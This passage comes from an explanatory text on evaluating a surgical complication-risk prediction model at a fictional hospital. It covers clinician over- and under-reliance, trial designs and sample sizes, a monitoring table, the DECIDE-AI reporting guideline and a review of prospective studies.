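| 4% | 4.5 | 32 | 7.1 |

A harmful switch is not always worse than dismissing an accurate score, even though the computer caused the mistake. The patient misses a review she needs whether the anaesthetist believes a falsely low score or dismisses an accurate high one. If the anaesthetist instead believes a falsely high score or dismisses an accurate low one, an unnecessary review wastes 20 minutes.

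Suppose the hospital counts a missed review as four times as bad as an unnecessary one. If every harmful switch led to a missed review and every lost helpful switch to an unnecessary one, the light's benefits and harms would balance when 7% of predictions were faulty. If those outcomes were reversed, they would balance at about 54%. The hospital should therefore record the direction of each error and weigh its consequences. Guo and colleagues propose a similar approach, measuring errors by the loss they cause. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) similarly argues that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

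The hospital can estimate the real share of faults from charts that its anaesthetists already review each year, which cover about 150 randomly chosen patients without a flag. If six of those charts contain a data error that wrongly kept the patient below the threshold, the estimated share is 4%, with a plausible range of about 1.5% to 8.5%. Reviews of flagged patients give a separate figure for falsely high scores.

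When only 4% of scores are faulty, the light seems to do more harm than good for most decisions. Before dropping it, the hospital could restrict it to situations where faults are common, such as when a kidney result has changed sharply since the last one. If a quarter of the scores in those situations are faulty, the light does slightly more good than harm, and clinicians see it less often. The results of the earlier trial of red, amber and green lights also need adjusting for the error rate. Half of its cases contained errors, so the gain might shrink or reverse where errors are rare.

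These projections assume that clinicians start with the same error rates in the clinic as in the test and react to faults in the same way, but neither is certain. Test cases are often harder than ordinary ones, and people who have just encountered four faults in ten cases may be more alert than usual. A more realistic test, with faults in 10% of cases, would need 40 cases per clinician to include four faults. That would take each clinician about four hours, and few surgeons would agree to it.

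### Designs for testing safeguards on real patients

A simulation can show that the safeguards improve clinicians' judgment, but the hospital needs to compare outcomes among real patients to learn whether patients benefit. Each of the usual designs for that comparison has a different weakness.

**Randomisation by patient** is the simplest design in principle. The fictional hospital would need less than a year to enrol several thousand people. But the same anaesthetist would see the safeguard for one patient and not for the next, and would probably carry habits formed with the safeguard over to patients without it. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would underestimate the safeguard's effect.

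**Randomisation by team** avoids most of this if staff don't move between teams, but it needs many teams. If the hospital randomly chose two of its five preoperative clinics, there would be only ten possible pairs, so the chosen pair would have the best results one time in ten by luck alone. Randomising 50 surgical teams would be much more convincing.

In a **staggered introduction**, all the clinics adopt the safeguard, one at a time and in random order. With five clinics starting two months apart, the hospital can compare clinics that have started with those still waiting, and each clinic's results with its own earlier ones. This suits a hospital that already plans to introduce the safeguard everywhere. The analyst must allow for changes over time, because more patients have the safeguard in later months, and the effect of a winter flu outbreak or a new surgical technique could be mistaken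 for the effect of the safeguard.

An **interrupted time series** can test a safeguard without randomisation. The analyst plots monthly results for perhaps two years before the safeguard is introduced and a year after, then looks for a sudden step or a new slope. This is better than comparing two averages because it shows whether results were already improving. It can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of another change in the same month, such as the opening of a new recovery ward. A second series that the safeguard shouldn't affect, such as complications in patients without a flag, can help reveal the effect of such a change.

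The hospital can also compare **patients just above and just below the threshold**. A patient with a score of 21% is very similar to one with 19%, but only the first is flagged for review. If complications drop abruptly at 20% instead of continuing to rise with the score, the reviews have probably prevented some. The comparison fails if staff re-enter data to push a patient over the threshold. It also can't show whether reviews help patients far above the threshold, such as one with a score of 50%, or whether a check that applies to everyone works.

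The test can also take years. Suppose 300 patients a year score between 18% and 20%, and another 300 between 20% and 22%. Detecting a one-fifth fall in complications would take at least 1,400 patients on each side of 20%, or more than four years of data.

For the fictional hospital, staggering the introduction of the safeguards is the most practical way to test their effect on measures that change quickly, such as completed reviews, refusals and delays. Effects on complications are harder to test with any design.

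### Why one hospital may miss a real effect

Suppose the whole programme of scores, reviews and safeguards cuts major complications from 10% to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 3,200 in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

Randomising teams raises the number of patients needed, because patients treated by the same team tend to have similar results. The intracluster correlation measures how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between teams. With 200 patients per team and a correlation of 0.01, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three. Each group then needs about 9,600 patients, or 48 teams.

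The fictional hospital has 50 teams, so each group would have 25 teams and 5,000 patients a year. Running the trial for longer wouldn't help. After two years, with 400 patients per team, each group would need about 16,000 patients but have 10,000. After three years, it would need about 22,400 and have 15,000. However long the trial ran, each group would need more than 32 teams (3,200 × 0.01), so the trial would have to recruit other hospitals or use each team's earlier results to remove some of the differences between teams.

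A fall from 10% to 8% is also optimistic. It means 200 fewer complications a year, but only 450 of the hospital's 1,000 complications occur in flagged patients, so the programme would have to prevent nearly half of those. A single safeguard will usually prevent far fewer. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9.5% would take about 55,000 patients in each group, even before adjusting for teams.

The test is easier if the hospital counts only flagged patients. It needs about 850 of them in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 24%, before adjusting for teams. With 30 flagged patients per team each year and the same correlation, its 50 teams would reach the adjusted number in about 20 months. A trial of the reviews is therefore feasible if it starts before the full launch, but it would be too small to test whether adding an amber light to the reviews makes a difference.

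A before-and-after comparison here would include 10,000 patients in each year, so it would very probably detect a fall from 10% to 8%, but it couldn't show that the safeguards caused the fall. A hospital with 1,000 operations a year would need more than three years of data both before and after the safeguards were introduced to detect the same fall. If a small trial finds no significant difference, the administrator shouldn't tell the board that the safeguards failed, because the confidence interval may include both a useful benefit and some harm.

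### A minimum set of measures

Because complications respond slowly and for many reasons, the hospital also needs measures that are closer to the safeguards themselves. The fictional hospital uses the following set, and chooses the limits before it sees any results:

| Measure | How the hospital gets it | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | Seeded cases once a year | More than 20% of correct first judgements become wrong |
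| Helpful switches | The same test | Fewer than half of wrong first judgements become correct |
| Under-reliance in practice | Complications in patients whose review a consultant cancelled | A rate close to that of other flagged patients |
| Refusals | Flagged patients whom surgeons refuse, or who decline, with their condition a year later | More refusals than before the launch, or any refusal based only on the score |
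| Delay | Days from referral to operation, for flagged and unflagged patients | A rise of more than a week in flagged patients that agreed preparation doesn't explain |
| Workload | Hours spent on reviews and checks, and the share of reviews done on time | More than the planned 677 hours a year, or fewer than 80% on time |
| Harm | Deaths, major complications and incident reports, by patient group | A result outside the control limits, or a serious incident linked to a score |

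Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. If the hospital made every consultant phone the model's owner before cancelling a review, cancellations would fall and under-reliance would appear to decrease, but the owner would spend afternoons taking calls and some patients would wait longer for their operations. An administrator who saw only the number of cancellations would miss these problems and want to extend the rule.

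A complication after a cancelled review doesn't by itself prove that the consultant relied too little on the prediction, and 150 cancellations a year are too few to compare individual consultants. Someone should read the charts of the patients who had complications and ask whether the consultant could have known at the time that the review was needed.

If harmful switches rise from one year to the next, clinicians may be checking the predictions less, or the hospital may have chosen harder test cases. Repeating a few cases in every test, without revealing their answers, makes the years easier to compare. A sudden improvement in the clinic could also come from drift in the model, so the analyst should look at the test and clinic results together.

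### What the DECIDE-AI guideline asks for

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first clinical studies of AI systems that support decisions, the stage between testing a model on records and running a large trial. An international group of experts published it in 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones, and it asks researchers to report:

- the system's intended use, including which patients and which clinicians it is for;
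- how the system fits into care, what data go into it and what its users see;
- how the researchers trained the users, and how closely the users followed the planned process;
- any changes to the system or the process during the study;
- how far users agreed with the recommendations, and why they departed from them;
- errors and harm, whether they came from the software, the data or the people using it;
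- how easy the system was to use, and how its users' performance changed with experience.

The fictional hospital's three-month launch in one clinic is this kind of study. Suppose the IT team moved the score to the top of the screen in the sixth week. The total number of completed reviews would not show the change, but a report that followed the guideline would describe it, and the analyst could show the results before and after it. Another hospital could then tell which version of the screen the results came from.

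A study that follows the DECIDE-AI guideline is easier to judge, but it may still have a weak design or an unfavourable result. The guideline sets no minimum accuracy or acceptable number of errors. It also covers users' agreement with the AI, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree. A hospital should also report the two switch rates, at least for its seeded cases.

### How few surgical models researchers have tested prospectively

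Hospitals can't rely on published trials for this testing. Mevik and colleagues screened 275 records for their 2026 review and found only 19 studies that prospectively tested a model for preventing surgical complications. Eight were randomised trials. Seven tested the Hypotension Prediction Index during surgery, and the eighth, Periop ORACLE, measured clinicians' predictions rather than patients' outcomes. The review therefore includes no randomised trial of whether a preoperative complication score reduces complications.

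Most of the other studies were small or measured something else. In one, 67 surgeons tried the MySurgeryRisk model on 100 cases, and seeing its predictions did not significantly change how well they predicted complications. In another, nine surgeons used a risk calculator in consultations and said it changed their interaction with the patient 44.7% of the time. That is encouraging for consent discussions, but the surgeons reported it themselves. None of the 19 studies met every item that Mevik and colleagues checked from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models.

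The reviewers conclude that current evidence does not consistently show better surgical outcomes. They still call the Hypotension Prediction Index ready for broader adoption, which seems premature given the weak evidence that it benefits patients.

The review's search ended in January 2025 and covered only some kinds of complication. It does not include the Danish colorectal study or the later trial of the index in 917 patients, which would give a fuller picture of whether models help but don't test safeguards either. The trials compare a model with usual care, or clinicians' judgements with and without a model. None compares the same surgical model with and without a second surgeon, a hidden score or a required reason for an override. A hospital that wants to know whether those measures work will have to test them itself, preferably with other hospitals that use the same model.
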